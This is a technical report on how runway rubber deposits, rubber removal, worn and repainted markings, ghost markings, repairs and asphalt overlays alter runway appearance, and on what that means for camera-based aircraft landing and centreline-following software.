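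AssistNet reached 99.5% accuracy on the validation images, though it still made some errors where taxiway markings were faded or partly hidden. The team had used validation tests to guide their changes, so the figure may be somewhat too high. More importantly, a network can tell white markings from yellow ones without finding exactly where a line runs, so the result gives little evidence of whether software can follow a centreline through rubber.

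### When airports remove rubber

Airports remove rubber mainly because it makes a wet runway slippery. The current American guidance dates from 1997, and the FAA still lists it as active. The latest amendment, from May 2025, only updates the list of approved friction testers. The guidance recommends these intervals for each runway end separately:

| Daily jet landings at one end | Friction test at least every | Suggested rubber removal every |
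|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16 to 30 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 31 to 90 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 91 to 150 | 1 month | 4 months |
| 151 to 210 | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| More than 210 | 1 week | 2 months |

If wide-body aircraft make up 20% or more of the traffic at one end of a runway, the airport should use the next row down in the table for that end. Suppose a runway receives 120 landings a day, 80% of them at one end. The busy end gets 96 landings and needs cleaning every four months, while the other gets 24 and needs cleaning once a year.

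The removal intervals are a planning aid, and the airport should set the actual date based on measured friction. A new grooved runway should score at least 0.72 on the Mu Meter, one of the approved testers, when tested wet at 65 km/h. If the average falls below 0.52 over 305 m or more, the FAA tells the airport to find the cause and correct it. If it falls below 0.42 over 152 m, and the neighbouring stretches are below 0.52, the airport should act immediately.

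This procedure does not limit how dark the pavement may become. The FAA warns that people cannot reliably judge friction or the success of a cleaning by eye, and it recommends paying contractors according to friction tests. International Airport Review's *Runway rubber removal is not about rubber removal* argues that a crew that removes all of the black stain is probably removing some of the concrete too. A properly cleaned runway may therefore still be visibly stained.

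Appearance still matters because, according to Simpson, the FAA tells airports to check during inspections whether rubber has hidden any markings. *Runway Rubber Removal Specification Development*, an older report, found that most airport and airbase managers judged rubber by eye instead of measuring friction, since friction testers were expensive and needed trained staff. A summary of guidance for American military airfields on WBDG, an online library of building standards, criticises this practice because managers sometimes remove rubber too often and sometimes too late. At such an airfield, how dark the runway became before each cleaning could depend on who was in charge.

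### What each method leaves behind

The FAA describes four methods of removal, and notes that airports use them to remove paint as well as rubber.

| Method | How it works | Pavement afterwards | Paint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water | Jets blast the rubber loose and carry it to the runway edge | Can be rougher than before; some stain may remain | At risk from the jets |
| Chemicals | A solvent loosens the rubber and the crew washes it away | Little changed if the crew rinses in time | Damaged if the solvent stays on too long |
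| Abrasive blasting | A spinning wheel throws hard particles at the surface, and the machine collects them | Texture depends on the machine's settings | At risk from the particles |
| Milling | A machine grinds away 3.2 to 4.8 mm of pavement | A newly exposed surface | Gone |

*Comparative Study of Water-Blasting Equipment for Airfield Surface Decontamination* measured runway texture before and after cleaning with ultra-high-pressure water, and found an improvement of at least 40% with every machine tested. Results in ordinary practice are less consistent. Simpson cites a study in which removal contracts improved friction only 40% of the time. The FAA describes outcomes ranging from no effect to complete removal of the rubber with serious damage to the pavement underneath, so it recommends that contractors clean a trial section first.

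On asphalt, forceful cleaning can also remove the dark bitumen from the stones. The cleaned area might then be lighter than the pavement beside it, so a dark band would become a pale one overnight. Chemical cleaning should be less likely to do this, but it can affect paint unevenly if the solvent stays longer in some places. A camera could then record clean pavement with a patchy centreline until the airport repaints it.

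Milling changes the runway surface the most. It would leave a 6 mm groove only about 1 to 3 mm deep. The FAA tells airports to restore grooves when 40% of them are 3 mm deep or less over 457 m, so milling a grooved touchdown zone would probably require new grooves as well as repainting.

Airports can also combine methods. Airport Improvement's *LaGuardia Addresses Unique Rubber Removal Needs* reports that the contractor at New York's LaGuardia uses both pressure washing and solvents. An engineer told only that an airport "removed the rubber" would not know whether the paint is intact, or whether the pavement is stained, clean or newly ground.

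### The cycle at a busy and a quiet airport

The band of rubber returns sooner after a cleaning when more aircraft land at that end of the runway. If each of an A320's four main tyres leaves a mark 0.35 m wide and 12 m long, one landing marks about 17 m². The marks from roughly 700 landings would add up to the area of one cleaned strip at Philadelphia, about 12,000 m². That many landings take 12 days at 60 a day, or nearly five months at five a day.

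Tyres touch only the high points of the surface and their marks overlap, so one pass does not blacken it. But a camera looking along the pavement at 3 degrees sees mainly those high points. At a busy runway end, most of the darkening could therefore return within a month or two of rubber removal.

The texture fills more slowly. Even if all the rubber worn off the tyres stayed in the touchdown zone, six months of 60 landings a day would leave an average layer only 0.2 mm thick, whereas the FAA recommends a texture depth of 1.14 mm for new pavement. So the runway may look much the same for most of the cycle while its friction is still falling. Images or test flights from the first weeks after a cleaning would then show the runway in an unusual state.

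Philadelphia's airport removes rubber every autumn and spring, which matches the FAA's interval for 31 to 90 daily landings. The cleaning vehicle works overnight for six to eight hours at a time. The airport's friction tester has no water supply of its own, so staff have to test when it rains. Airport Industry-News published the airport's article on 4 January 2022, so the cleaning it describes probably took place in autumn 2021. If the airport kept to its schedule, the touchdown zones lightened that autumn, darkened over the winter and lightened again in spring 2022.

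The largest airports may not have such a clear cycle. The manager at Jetting Systems says these airports clean their runways three to five times a week, for up to four hours a night. That is far more often than the FAA suggests, so each session may cover only part of the rubber. The touchdown zone would then always be a patchwork of dark and recently cleaned areas, and its appearance would not change on any single date.

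A quiet airport may have no cycle of rubber buildup and removal. Simpson cites research showing that significant rubber deposits are rare on runways where the total landing weight of arriving aircraft is less than 250 million pounds a year, or about five landings a day by 65-tonne aircraft. The FAA's two-year interval covers such a runway, but a crew might find little rubber to remove, and the pavement's appearance would depend mostly on its age.

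Resurfacing interrupts the cycle of rubber buildup and removal. Philadelphia International Airport began resurfacing its main runway in September 2024, except for an extension built in 2016 (*PHL Runway 9R-27L Rehabilitation Project Begins*). The old asphalt dated from 2010, so it was probably pale enough for rubber to show clearly. Wherever the new, darker asphalt covers a touchdown zone, the first months of rubber will be much harder to see.

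## Markings that fade and are repainted

Airports repaint runway markings far more often than they resurface the pavement, so a stripe can go from worn to fresh several times on the same surface. "Faded" can describe four kinds of wear, only three of which are visible in a daylight image.

### Four kinds of wear

Runway markings can lose coverage as paint comes off and exposes the pavement, or lose whiteness as the paint stains or darkens. They can also lose retroreflectivity, which is how strongly they return light towards its source. Crews make markings retroreflective by scattering small glass beads on the wet paint. Each bead focuses light onto the paint beneath it and sends it back roughly the way it came, so the marking shines in an aircraft's landing lights until traffic knocks the beads out. Rubber or dirt can also cover paint that is still sound.

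Inspectors used to judge all this by eye. *Development of Methods for Determining Airport Pavement Marking Effectiveness* (Cyrus, 2003) proposed replacing personal opinion with a separate test for each of the first three kinds of wear. A marking that fails any one test fails overall.

| Kind of wear | Test and limit for a white marking | Effect on a daylight image |
|---|---|---|
| Lost coverage | Count the bare squares under a transparent grid of 100; at least 50% must have paint | Less contrast, and a ragged shape up close |
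| Lost whiteness | Measure colour and brightness with a hand-held instrument; both must fall within set ranges | Less contrast, often with a yellow or brown tint |
| Lost retroreflectivity | Shine a light at a low angle and measure what returns; at least 100 mcd/m²/lx | Almost none |
| Rubber or dirt on sound paint | No separate test | Less contrast until somebody cleans the surface |

The unit mcd/m²/lx expresses how bright the marking looks per unit of light that reaches it. Beads reflect light back toward its source in a narrow cone. In daylight the source is the sun, so a camera on a 3 degree approach would catch the effect only if the sun were almost exactly behind the aircraft, about 3 degrees above the horizon. A marking can therefore lose every bead and still look the same in nearly all daylight images.

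In *Surface Marking Durability Study*, Cyrus, Healey and colleagues (2019) measured freshly painted white stripes at Atlantic City. Four of the five paints scored only 43 to 54 without beads, about half the limit for beaded markings, although their colour was fine. The same four scored 286 to 416 with ordinary beads.

The limit of 100 is not very firm even for night use. It came from a highway project, and Cyrus checked it by asking people to judge stripes after dark. On new asphalt, none of twelve judges accepted a white stripe that measured 68, two accepted one at 88, and nine accepted one at 131. But on a concrete taxiway, all three judges rejected a stripe at 123 and accepted one at 109. Cyrus called for more field studies, and the 2019 team still described the limits as proposed.

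An average can also hide large differences along one line. A van-mounted instrument took 92 readings along a runway centreline at Atlantic City. Their average of 128 passes, but the readings ranged from 51 to 316, and 29 were below 100.

### How much contrast a passing marking can lose

Coverage and whiteness matter more to a daylight camera. If paint of reflectance $\rho_p$ covers a share $p$ of a stripe on pavement of reflectance $\rho_b$, then from a distance at which the bare spots blur together the stripe's contrast is

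$$C = p\,\frac{\rho_p - \rho_b}{\rho_b}.$$

A stripe at the 50% coverage limit therefore has half its original contrast. Cyrus set that limit after talking to inspectors and examining markings, because below it people standing near the paint struggle to tell what a marking represents. Cyrus did not intend it to predict what software can find from a kilometre away.

The limits on whiteness are looser. Cyrus accepted white markings with a reflectance from about 0.29 to 0.86, simply the lowest and highest readings from the study's sample panels and markings. The table compares good paint, at the reflectance of 0.60 assumed in earlier sections, with paint that barely passes.

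| Pavement | Good paint, full coverage | Darkest passing paint, full coverage | Darkest passing paint, half coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New asphalt | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Old asphalt | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| New concrete | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Old concrete | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

On old asphalt, a stripe could lose about 85% of its contrast and still pass both tests. On new concrete, the darkest paint that passes would be darker than the pavement. A certificate that the markings meet these limits is therefore weak evidence that they look as they did in the validation images.

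### Stains

White runway paint can turn yellow. *Paint and Bead Durability Study* (Cyrus, 2003) reports a year of measurements on test stripes at Atlantic City. The stripes used paint from three manufacturers and were applied to old asphalt, newer asphalt and concrete. The white paint on asphalt began to yellow within three months. Cyrus saw the same yellowing at three airports in Massachusetts and blamed acid rain and oil washing out of the asphalt.

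Rust can also discolour markings. New Hampshire's transport department found that iron in the sand and stone of some asphalt rusts and stains the paint yellowish-brown, enough to affect whether white markings meet the federal colour standards (NHDOT, 2020). A photograph in an earlier study shows white paint on grooved pavement and stained paint on pavement without grooves (NHDOT, 2015). One photograph is thin evidence, but grooves may reduce staining, probably by carrying rusty water away before it spreads over the paint.

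By contrast, nearly all the white stripes that Cyrus and colleagues followed from 2017 to 2018 kept their colour for a year. The difference could come from the paint or the pavement, so a tester can't assume that white markings yellow at the same rate everywhere. However, the team plotted colour on a chart of hue, where white and grey lie close together, so a white stripe could stay in the white region even if a film of black rubber made it much darker.

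Staining matters most to software that relies on colour. Ganeriwala and colleagues adapted a program that picks out white pixels. Such a program could miss a stained line that a person would easily find.

### How long markings last

The 2019 study gives the clearest measurements of service life because it tested the same kinds of stripes in two places with similar weather and very different traffic. The stripes, each 1.8 m by 0.3 m, were painted on a quiet ramp at Atlantic City and on a high-speed exit taxiway at Newark that carries about 51,000 aircraft a year. The team measured them about once a month.

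At Atlantic City, the markings changed little in a year, and retroreflectivity rose on 52% of the stripes. At Newark, 16 of the 54 beaded stripes fell below the proposed minimums within a week, and all but one did so within a month. Crews then blasted off the tire rubber with water, and half of the 54 recovered. By September only two were above the minimum, and after another cleaning 30 recovered. Stripes kept falling below the minimum and recovering after cleanings until April 2018. That month, all the stripes were below the minimum even though crews had just cleaned them, and the team declared every marking failed.

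Cleaning reversed many of the early losses, so most of them came from rubber covering sound paint. But no stripe returned to its original value. Cyrus and colleagues suspect that wheels and water jets had knocked beads out. If so, each cleaning partly restored the markings but also wore them down.

Newark's crews also cleared snow from the taxiway, and the study could not separate plough damage from damage done by traffic and cleaning. Ploughs didn't cause the first failures in spring or the low point in September, because both came before any snow. They may have contributed to the final failure, because the markings recovered after the autumn cleaning but not after the cleaning that followed winter.

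We can infer little from these failures about how the markings look in daylight, because most were due to low retroreflectivity. The team's photographs from July 2017 still show white stripes, although rubber partly hides them. However, a photograph of a yellow stripe after a year shows missing paint and exposed asphalt. The results also come from only one climate. The FAA's *Airport Marking* lists other test stripes at Phoenix and Fort Lauderdale, where snow would not be a factor.

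Other evidence on how long markings last varies widely. Airport Improvement reports one airport's forecast that the markings on a newly overlaid runway would last four to five years. In the durability study, Cyrus found that paint on patched concrete was gone within three months. Paint generally lasted longer on asphalt than on concrete, which is a problem for runways with concrete ends, where the threshold stripes have little contrast even when the concrete is new.

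Markings on the same runway also wear at different rates. Most of the wheels, rubber and water jets that wear the centreline in the touchdown zone miss the threshold stripes, so a network could find the stripes easily on approach and then have to follow a centreline in much worse condition after touchdown.

### What a repainting changes

Markings wear over months, but a crew can repaint them in one night. Suppose paint still covers 60% of a stripe on old asphalt, and that paint has darkened to a reflectance of 0.45. If the asphalt's reflectance is 0.15, the stripe's contrast is 0.6 × (0.45 − 0.15)/0.15 = 1.2. Fresh paint raises the contrast to 3.0. If the airport adds black borders at the same time, the stripe's outline changes too.

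Repainting also makes the edges straight and sharp, but this shows in camera images only at close range. If wear has made the outer 15 cm of a stripe ragged, the ragged part spans about half a pixel in a LARD 2.0 image taken from 280 m and nearly 7 pixels in one taken from 20 m. The sharper edge therefore matters much more to a system that steers along the centreline than to one that guides the approach.

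A runway may be painted several times after one resurfacing. If it must reopen before the new asphalt has cured, the airport applies a temporary coat at half the normal thickness. If crews then cut grooves in the runway, each marking loses about a sixth of its paint and contrast. The permanent coat comes later, so images from the first, fifth and tenth weeks could show three versions of the same marking.

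Paint builds up each time a marking is repainted, which limits how often this can be done. Cyrus recommends at most about four layers, or 1.5 mm of paint, because thicker paint shrinks as it dries and peels away. At New Bedford in Massachusetts, about eight layers were coming off in sheets. Peeling like this can make a complete stripe patchy much faster than ordinary wear does. Airport Improvement quotes Denver's maintenance director as saying that staff used to spend all summer refreshing markings and that paint had built up to an unacceptable level in places. An airport that repaints a line every year would reach Cyrus's limit in four years, and would then have to remove the old paint before adding more.

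### Ghost markings

Removing paint usually leaves a trace, called a ghost marking. In *Airfield pavement markings*, a Transportation Research Board guide, Pike and Speidel (2022) warn that removal can leave scars that stay visible for years and that pilots and ground staff can mistake for active markings.

On asphalt, removing paint can leave a pale scar, as forceful rubber removal can. A scar with a reflectance of 0.22 on old asphalt with a reflectance of 0.15 would have a contrast of about 0.5. A fresh line has a contrast of 3.0, but the worst marking that would still pass inspection on the same pavement also has a contrast of about 0.5. A detector sensitive enough to find badly worn lines may therefore also detect scars left by removed ones.

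Covering the old line with black paint causes a different problem, because it leaves a dark stripe of the same shape, with a contrast of about −0.7 on old asphalt. Cyrus observed that black paint gradually blends into the asphalt and looks grey if a crew accidentally scatters beads on it.

A ghost's effect depends on distance. Take an old centreline, removed but still visible, 1 m to the left of a new one. From 1,000 m the two are less than a pixel apart and merge into one blurred line. If software takes the brightness-weighted middle of that line, the ghost pulls the result to the left by

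$$\frac{0.5 \times 1\ \text{m}}{3.0 + 0.5} \approx 0.14\ \text{m},$$

which hardly matters. From 20 m the lines are 44 pixels apart, so they no longer blend, and the software has to choose one. If it chooses the ghost, the error is the full 1 m.

Choosing between the new line and the scar of the old one is harder in the gaps between the new line's dashes, or where rubber has covered the new paint but not the scar. The light can also change which is brighter. A scar smoother than the pavement could shine when viewed towards a low sun, while the matte paint beside it does not.

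### Where the new paint lies

Crews might not put new paint exactly where the old paint was. Companies that survey airport markings assess placement separately from wear. Airport Improvement describes a survey that separately scored paint adhesion, visibility, and compliance with the required dimensions and alignment. A bright new line can score well on adhesion and visibility but badly on compliance.

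A displaced line is a problem for a landing system because the software compares the picture with stored coordinates. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues had to correct stored runway corners. These were usually a few metres off, and could be further off where an airport had renewed its markings or the satellite imagery was misaligned. They identify repainting as a source of error but don't give the typical size of that error.

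Their correction has four steps:

1. For each threshold, they place a virtual camera directly above the middle of it, at a fixed height, facing straight down and aligned with the runway.
2. They look through the images and discard any in which the runway or its threshold markings are missing.
3. Their trained detector draws a box around the threshold stripes. They take the two bottom corners of the box as the corners of the runway.
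4. They convert those two points from pixels into latitude and longitude, using the known position of the camera and the properties of its lens.

The last step is simple for a camera facing straight down. A point $u$ pixels from the centre of the image lies

$$x = \frac{h\,u}{f}$$

metres from the point below the camera, where $h$ is the height above the ground and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. A 1% error in height moves a corner 22 m from the centre by 0.22 m, which is why Bougacha and colleagues stress that the tool must set the height above ground precisely.

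The same runway appears at slightly different coordinates in each virtual globe and simulator, so the corner correction was repeated for each one. The resulting labels are accurate for images from that source, but they do not give the true position of the paint on the ground today. If a satellite photographed the runway before a repainting, the corrected corners describe the old stripes.

The third step also makes the result depend on the paint. With equal stripes and gaps, the twelve threshold stripes on a 45 m runway span about 42 m, so the corners of the block are not the corners of the pavement. If a crew repainted the block a metre to one side, both corners recorded by the same procedure would shift by a metre, although the pavement had not moved.

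### A runway marked 1 m too narrow

Suppose software estimates distance from the width between the painted edge lines. It measures that width as $w$ pixels and knows from its database that the lines are $W_{\text{stored}}$ metres apart. Its estimate is

$$\hat{D} = \frac{f\,W_{\text{stored}}}{w}.$$

The true distance $D$ and the true width $W$ determine the measurement, $w = fW/D$. Putting this into the first equation gives

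$$\hat{D} = D\,\frac{W_{\text{stored}}}{W}.$$

If the database lists the lines as 45 m apart but the crew has painted them 44 m apart, the software overestimates the distance by a factor of 45/44, or 2.3%, which is 23 m at 1,000 m.

The result does not depend on the focal length or the pixel measurement. The network in this example has located both lines perfectly, and the error comes entirely from the stored width. A better camera or a better-trained network would produce the same wrong distance more precisely.

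Averaging over many frames doesn't reduce the distance error caused by a wrong width either, because that error has the same sign and the same percentage in every frame. A one-pixel detection error causes a similar distance error at 1,000 m, about 25 m, but it varies from frame to frame, so averaging reduces it. The wrong width also matters relatively more as the aircraft gets closer. At 280 m, it causes an error of about 6 m, compared with about 2 m for a one-pixel detection error.

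The resulting guidance error is smaller than 23 m. If width alone sets the scale, the software overestimates both the aircraft's distance and its height above the runway by 2.3%, and the two errors largely cancel when it calculates whether the aircraft is on a 3 degree glide path. For a path that aims 305 m beyond the threshold, the remaining error is about 0.4 m at any distance. One metre of narrowing is therefore tolerable on approach, but a system that uses the absolute distance or height, for example to time a manoeuvre, is subject to the full error.

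If the crew paints every line half a metre to the left, the computed sideways position is wrong by half a metre all the way from 6,000 m to touchdown. If only one edge line moves inwards by 1 m, the marked width shrinks to 44 m and the midpoint between the edge lines shifts by half a metre, so both effects occur together.

Software could catch the wrong width by comparing it with an unchanged feature, such as the length of the runway or the position of the aiming point. But at a distance of 1,000 m, the difference between a width of 44 m and 45 m is 0.9 pixels, which looks like ordinary measurement noise. At 280 m it is 3.2 pixels and much easier to recognise. Measuring the painted lines after repainting and updating the database is more reliable.

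### What road lines can and cannot tell

None of these FAA tests ran a neural network on camera images of the worn stripes, so they don't show the contrast below which a network fails to detect a line. Results on runway images give only weak evidence. Jackson and colleagues' line detector missed two runways with worn threshold stripes, and Ganeriwala and colleagues' network made some of its errors where taxiway paint had faded.

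The most similar problem is detecting faded lane lines with a car's lane-keeping camera, and the geometry is also similar. A camera 1.3 m above the road views a line 20 m ahead at about 3.7 degrees, close to the angle of a landing approach. With the same lens and sensor as in LARD 2.0, a road line 15 cm wide spans nearly 7 pixels at that distance, while a threshold stripe spans nearly 6 from 280 m. A contrast limit measured with a car would therefore be most relevant to the last few hundred metres of an approach. At 1,550 m, where a stripe is one pixel wide, the limit would probably have to be higher because the image shows much less of the stripe's shape.

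Haze also makes a stripe with the same measured contrast on the ground look fainter to a landing camera than to a car's, because the landing camera sees it from farther away. When visibility is 10 km, haze scatters extra light into the picture and removes roughly a third of the brightness difference between paint and pavement 1,000 m away, but almost none of it at 20 m.

Approach software, however, can check a line against more information than a car's software can. A car may have only the two lines beside it, and the ghost of a removed line, its still-visible trace, can run next to a new one for a long way. A landing system has data on the runway's width, length and heading, so it can reject a ghost edge line that would make the runway 5 m too wide. That advantage shrinks after touchdown, when the aircraft may be following only the centreline and a ghost 1 m to the side has the correct width,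 direction and dash length.

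## Patches, sealed cracks and resurfacing

Unlike repainting, repairs replace some or all of the pavement. They can also leave straight dark or pale shapes that resemble markings.

### Six kinds of work

Crack sealing fills a crack to keep water out. Patching cuts out damaged pavement and fills the hole with new material. A surface treatment is a thin coat over the existing pavement. Milling grinds off the top of the pavement, an overlay adds a new layer, and reconstruction replaces the whole structure. The table lists these methods by how much of the runway image they change, from least to most.

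| Work | Part of the runway changed | Colour against old pavement | How long the difference lasts | How often it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack sealing | Lines up to 2.5 cm wide | Black | As long as the sealant | Whenever cracks open |
| Patching | From under 0.5 m² to a whole concrete slab | Asphalt darker, concrete paler | Up to about ten years | Routinely |
| Surface treatment | Usually the whole surface, including markings | Black or stone-coloured | Until the thin coat wears | When the surface weathers |
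| Milling | The whole area due for paving | Depends on the stone | Hours to weeks, until paving | Usually once per overlay |
| Overlay | The whole surface and every marking | Black if asphalt | Ten years or more | After 14 years at Philadelphia |
| Reconstruction | Everything, sometimes including the runway's shape | Depends on the new material | Ten years or more | Designed to last at least 20 years |

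The sizes and the design life come from the FAA's *Guidelines and Procedures for Maintenance of Airport Pavements* (2014). The colours and most of the durations are inferences from the materials. The FAA asks for patching asphalt of at least the same quality as the existing pavement, but a patch that meets this standard may still contain stone of a different colour.

The name of a job may not show whether it made the runway darker or paler, either. "Sealing" a runway could mean applying a slurry seal, which leaves a black film, or a chip seal, which leaves a layer of loose-laid stone on top. Both treatments are in the FAA's *Airport Construction Standards (AC 150/5370-10)*.

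Two airports can also treat the same damage differently. CAPTG (2013), a Canadian group concerned with airfield pavements, lists three options for stable cracks under 3 mm wide: do nothing, spray on a thin coat of asphalt (a fog seal), or apply a surface treatment. Doing nothing doesn't change the runway's appearance, but either of the other options could turn large areas black.

### How long a patch stands out

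According to ACRP (2016), an American airport research programme, most airports with asphalt pavement routinely patch small areas. A new patch is darker than the old asphalt around it, but both keep getting lighter. If they follow the same ageing curve from the NCAT road study, and the pavement was $T$ years old when the crew laid the patch, the difference in reflectance $t$ years later is

$$\rho_{\text{pavement}} - \rho_{\text{patch}} = a \ln\left(1 + \frac{T}{t}\right).$$

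The difference shrinks quickly at first and then slowly. For a patch in ten-year-old asphalt, the curves give these contrasts with the surrounding pavement:

| Age of the patch | Pale stone (Iowa) | Dark stone (Mississippi) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 5 years | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 10 years | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Patches usually deteriorate faster than the original pavement, according to the FAA, so many won't last long enough to blend in. The Florida Department of Transportation distinguishes permanent repairs, which address the cause of the damage, from emergency repairs, which only reduce its effects. After an emergency repair, a crew may have to patch the same spot again, and each new patch would be dark again.

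Patches in concrete can change more abruptly. Airports may fill a broken area with asphalt, but the FAA considers full-depth asphalt repairs temporary. Based on the reflectance values in earlier sections, the asphalt has a contrast of −0.4 with the old concrete around it, and the new concrete that replaces it has a contrast of 0.9. The spot therefore goes from much darker than its surroundings to much paler, possibly within a few months.

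### Repairs that resemble markings

Cracks often wander, but most repairs have straight edges because crews cut them with saws. The table compares common repairs on old asphalt to a painted centreline, using the LARD 2.0 camera and an assumed sealant reflectance of 5%.

| Feature | Width | Pixels at 280 m | Pixels at 20 m | Contrast up close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed crack | 2.5 cm | 0.08 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
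| Asphalt strip over a wide crack | 0.6 m | 1.9 | 27 | −0.3 |
| Square patch of 0.5 m² | 0.7 m | 2.2 | 31 | −0.3 |
| Centreline in good paint | 0.9 m | 2.9 | 40 | 3.0 |

A sealed crack is too thin to matter on approach, but it could appear as a fine black line to a camera following the centreline, most likely if the crack runs parallel to the centreline. The FAA tells crews to leave the sealant 6 to 9 mm below the pavement surface. At a viewing angle of 3 degrees, the line of sight drops only 1.3 mm while crossing a 2.5 cm gap, so the camera records the far wall of a crack that runs across the runway and none of its sealant. The sealant can be visible in a crack that runs along the runway, because the line of sight follows the crack's length.

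Such cracks are common because pavers lay asphalt in long lanes, and cracks can form along the joints between them, especially if the joints are badly built. Guidance from AAPTP, a research programme on airfield asphalt, lists crack sealing and partial- or full-depth repairs as treatments for damaged joints. For cracks wider than 2.5 cm, the FAA's method is to cut out a strip 0.6 m wide, centred on the crack, and fill the gap with fresh asphalt. A long joint repaired this way would become a straight dark strip, parallel to the centreline and two-thirds as wide.

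If the lanes are 4.5 m wide, a 45 m runway has nine joints, and the middle one lies under the centreline. In the 24 m gaps between centreline dashes, the joints may be the only lines on the pavement. Software that followed a joint next to the middle one would steer 4.5 m off-centre. The middle joint could help by marking the centreline between dashes, but a network that had learned to rely on it would lose that cue when an overlay covered it.

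A simple edge detector can respond to the sides of a dark repair strip as it does to those of a white line, because it measures how sharply brightness changes but not the direction of the change. A detector that requires a bright centre would reject the strip, but it might still accept the paler pavement between two parallel dark repairs.

Concrete repairs can be brighter than the pavement around them. The FAA tells crews to cut square areas for broken corners and rectangular ones for chipped joints, and the repair's edges usually follow the slab joints. A new slab in old concrete has a contrast of 0.9, three times that of the worst marking that would pass inspection on the same pavement. If slabs are 5 m square, a block two slabs wide and nine long measures 10 m by 45 m, almost the same size as an aiming point marking. A repair of exactly that shape would be unusual, but a single new slab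 would be 16 pixels wide at 280 m.

### What tests on roads found

The resemblances described above are inferred from size and brightness. The closest tests used road images. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built road scenes in a driving simulator, with and without features that could mislead a lane detector. They trained seven detectors on 40,000 ordinary images and compared the detectors' accuracy on the two versions of the scenes. A detected lane point counted as correct if it was within 20 pixels of its true position.

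One group of scenes contained cracks, repairs, tyre marks or guard rails, and some of the repairs looked like lane lines. These features lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points, ranging from 0.8 for one detector to 4.0 for another. Shadows caused a larger average loss of 7.2 points. Some of the shadow scenes used railings because the strips of light between their shadows resemble lane markings. Pale pavement between dark repairs might also resemble them.

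The average loss for the first group combines four kinds of feature, so repairs alone could have a larger or smaller effect. A small average can also hide serious local errors. Zhang and colleagues connected some of the scenes to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system used in real cars, and started the simulated car 5 to 10 m before each misleading feature. In the road-damage test, the car strayed more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds in 92% of frames. In one scene, tyre marks led to a collision with a wall. These driving tests used only two types of feature from each group, so the 92% is not an estimate of how often repairs cause steering errors. The results do suggest that engineers should examine performance at each repair as well as the average over a whole drive.

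Damage-detection software makes similar mistakes. *Crack-pot* (2018) describes a road-damage detector that reported repair patches as cracks or potholes. *Pixel-Level Pavement Distress Assessment Using Instance Segmentation* (2026) reports that painted road markings and oil stains were detected as cracks because of their long shape or high contrast. The error that matters for landing is the reverse, mistaking a crack for paint. These results are only weak evidence that a network trained to find markings would make that error, because it has learned a different task.

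### An overlay from the night before to a year after

In this example, an airport mills an old asphalt runway with worn markings, lays new asphalt, and reopens the runway before the asphalt has cured. The table shows how one part of the touchdown zone changes, using the reflectance values from earlier sections.

| Stage | Surface | Contrast of markings | Do aircraft land on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
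| Night before work | Grey asphalt with rubber, patches and sealed cracks | About 1.2 where free of rubber | Yes |
| After milling | Rough, freshly cut asphalt and stone | No markings | Normally not |
| After paving | Smooth black asphalt | No markings | Not until painted |
| Reopening | Black asphalt with thin temporary markings | Up to 5.0 | Yes |
| About a month later | The same asphalt with new grooves | Up to 4.2 | Yes |
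| After permanent painting | Grooved black asphalt with a full coat of paint | About 5.0 | Yes |
| First months of traffic | Rubber builds up in the wheel paths | As low as 1.7 under heavy rubber | Yes |
| One year after paving | Asphalt starting to turn grey | About 5.0 where clean | Yes |

Milling removes the old paint and rubber along with the top of any patches. Burlington International Airport's specification for such a project requires the milled surface to be free of gouges, ridges and oil film. The crew then sprays on a thin layer of asphalt emulsion, called a tack coat, to bond the new layer to the old. Aircraft don't normally land between these steps because loose stone can damage engines and propellers.

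The runway can reopen with temporary markings. NHDOT's *Pavement Paint Study Implementation* (2020) allows them to use only 30 to 50% of the usual amount of paint, and warns that glass beads stick poorly to such a thin coat. Airports certified for airline service must issue a notice to pilots about any markings that don't meet the FAA standard, including temporary ones without beads.

Thin paint may produce a strong contrast in daylight. If it hides a share $p$ of the new asphalt, its contrast is $5p$. Hiding 60% is enough to match fresh paint on old asphalt, which has a contrast of 3.0, and hiding 24% is enough to match the worn markings from the night before. A camera may therefore detect the temporary markings more easily than the old ones, provided the crew painted them in the right places.

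The wait before permanent painting depends partly on the paint. The FAA's *Runway and Taxiway Painting* (1978) allowed one type of paint after 24 hours but recommended waiting 30 days for another. The longer wait let the asphalt cure so that the paint wouldn't peel or blister. Under NHDOT's more recent method, a crew applies a thin primer coat and waits at least 24 hours before adding a full coat with beads.

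Crews cut grooves into the new pavement about a month after paving. The saws remove a sixth of the temporary paint, which reduces the highest possible contrast from 5.0 to 4.2. The grooves also make the pavement's brightness depend on the direction of the sun, and they remain after the permanent coat restores the paint.

The first rubber deposits barely show on the new asphalt. At a busy runway end, however, heavy deposits could lower the centreline's contrast to 1.7 within months, while the pavement beside it still looks new.

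Greying is harder to estimate over the first year, because the NCAT formula fails for the first few weeks, giving values near or below zero. If a runway starts at 0.07, the bottom of the measured range for new asphalt, and reaches 0.10 after a year, the contrast of clean white paint falls from 7.6 to 5.0. Asphalt that starts at the upper end of the range might barely change.

### Three projects with dates

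Projects don't always keep to this timetable. At Porter County in 2016, crews began painting days after they finished paving, well short of the 30 days recommended in 1978 for one paint. Testers also need more categories than "before" and "after", because the time-lapse camera there recorded old asphalt, milled asphalt, soil, unmarked new asphalt and painted asphalt within nine weeks.

At Redding, the interim stage lasted much longer. After the runway reopened in October 2025, aircraft used a newly black surface without its final markings for about five months. If an engineer had considered that stage too brief to test, the tests would not have covered a winter of landings.

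An overlay may also stop short of the runway's end. Philadelphia's project, which began in 2024, left out an extension built in 2016, so the finished runway has surfaces of two ages. If both are asphalt, the newer one would be darker, and the border between them would cross the full width of the runway. From far away, software could mistake that border for the end of the pavement.

### Asphalt over concrete

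Covering a concrete runway with asphalt changes its colour most. If the concrete is old, the contrast of good white paint with the surface rises from 2.3 to 5.0. The runway as a whole may become harder to find from far away, because its contrast with green grass falls from 0.8 to zero. If the concrete still reflects 35% of light, covering it would turn the runway from lighter than dry soil to much darker.

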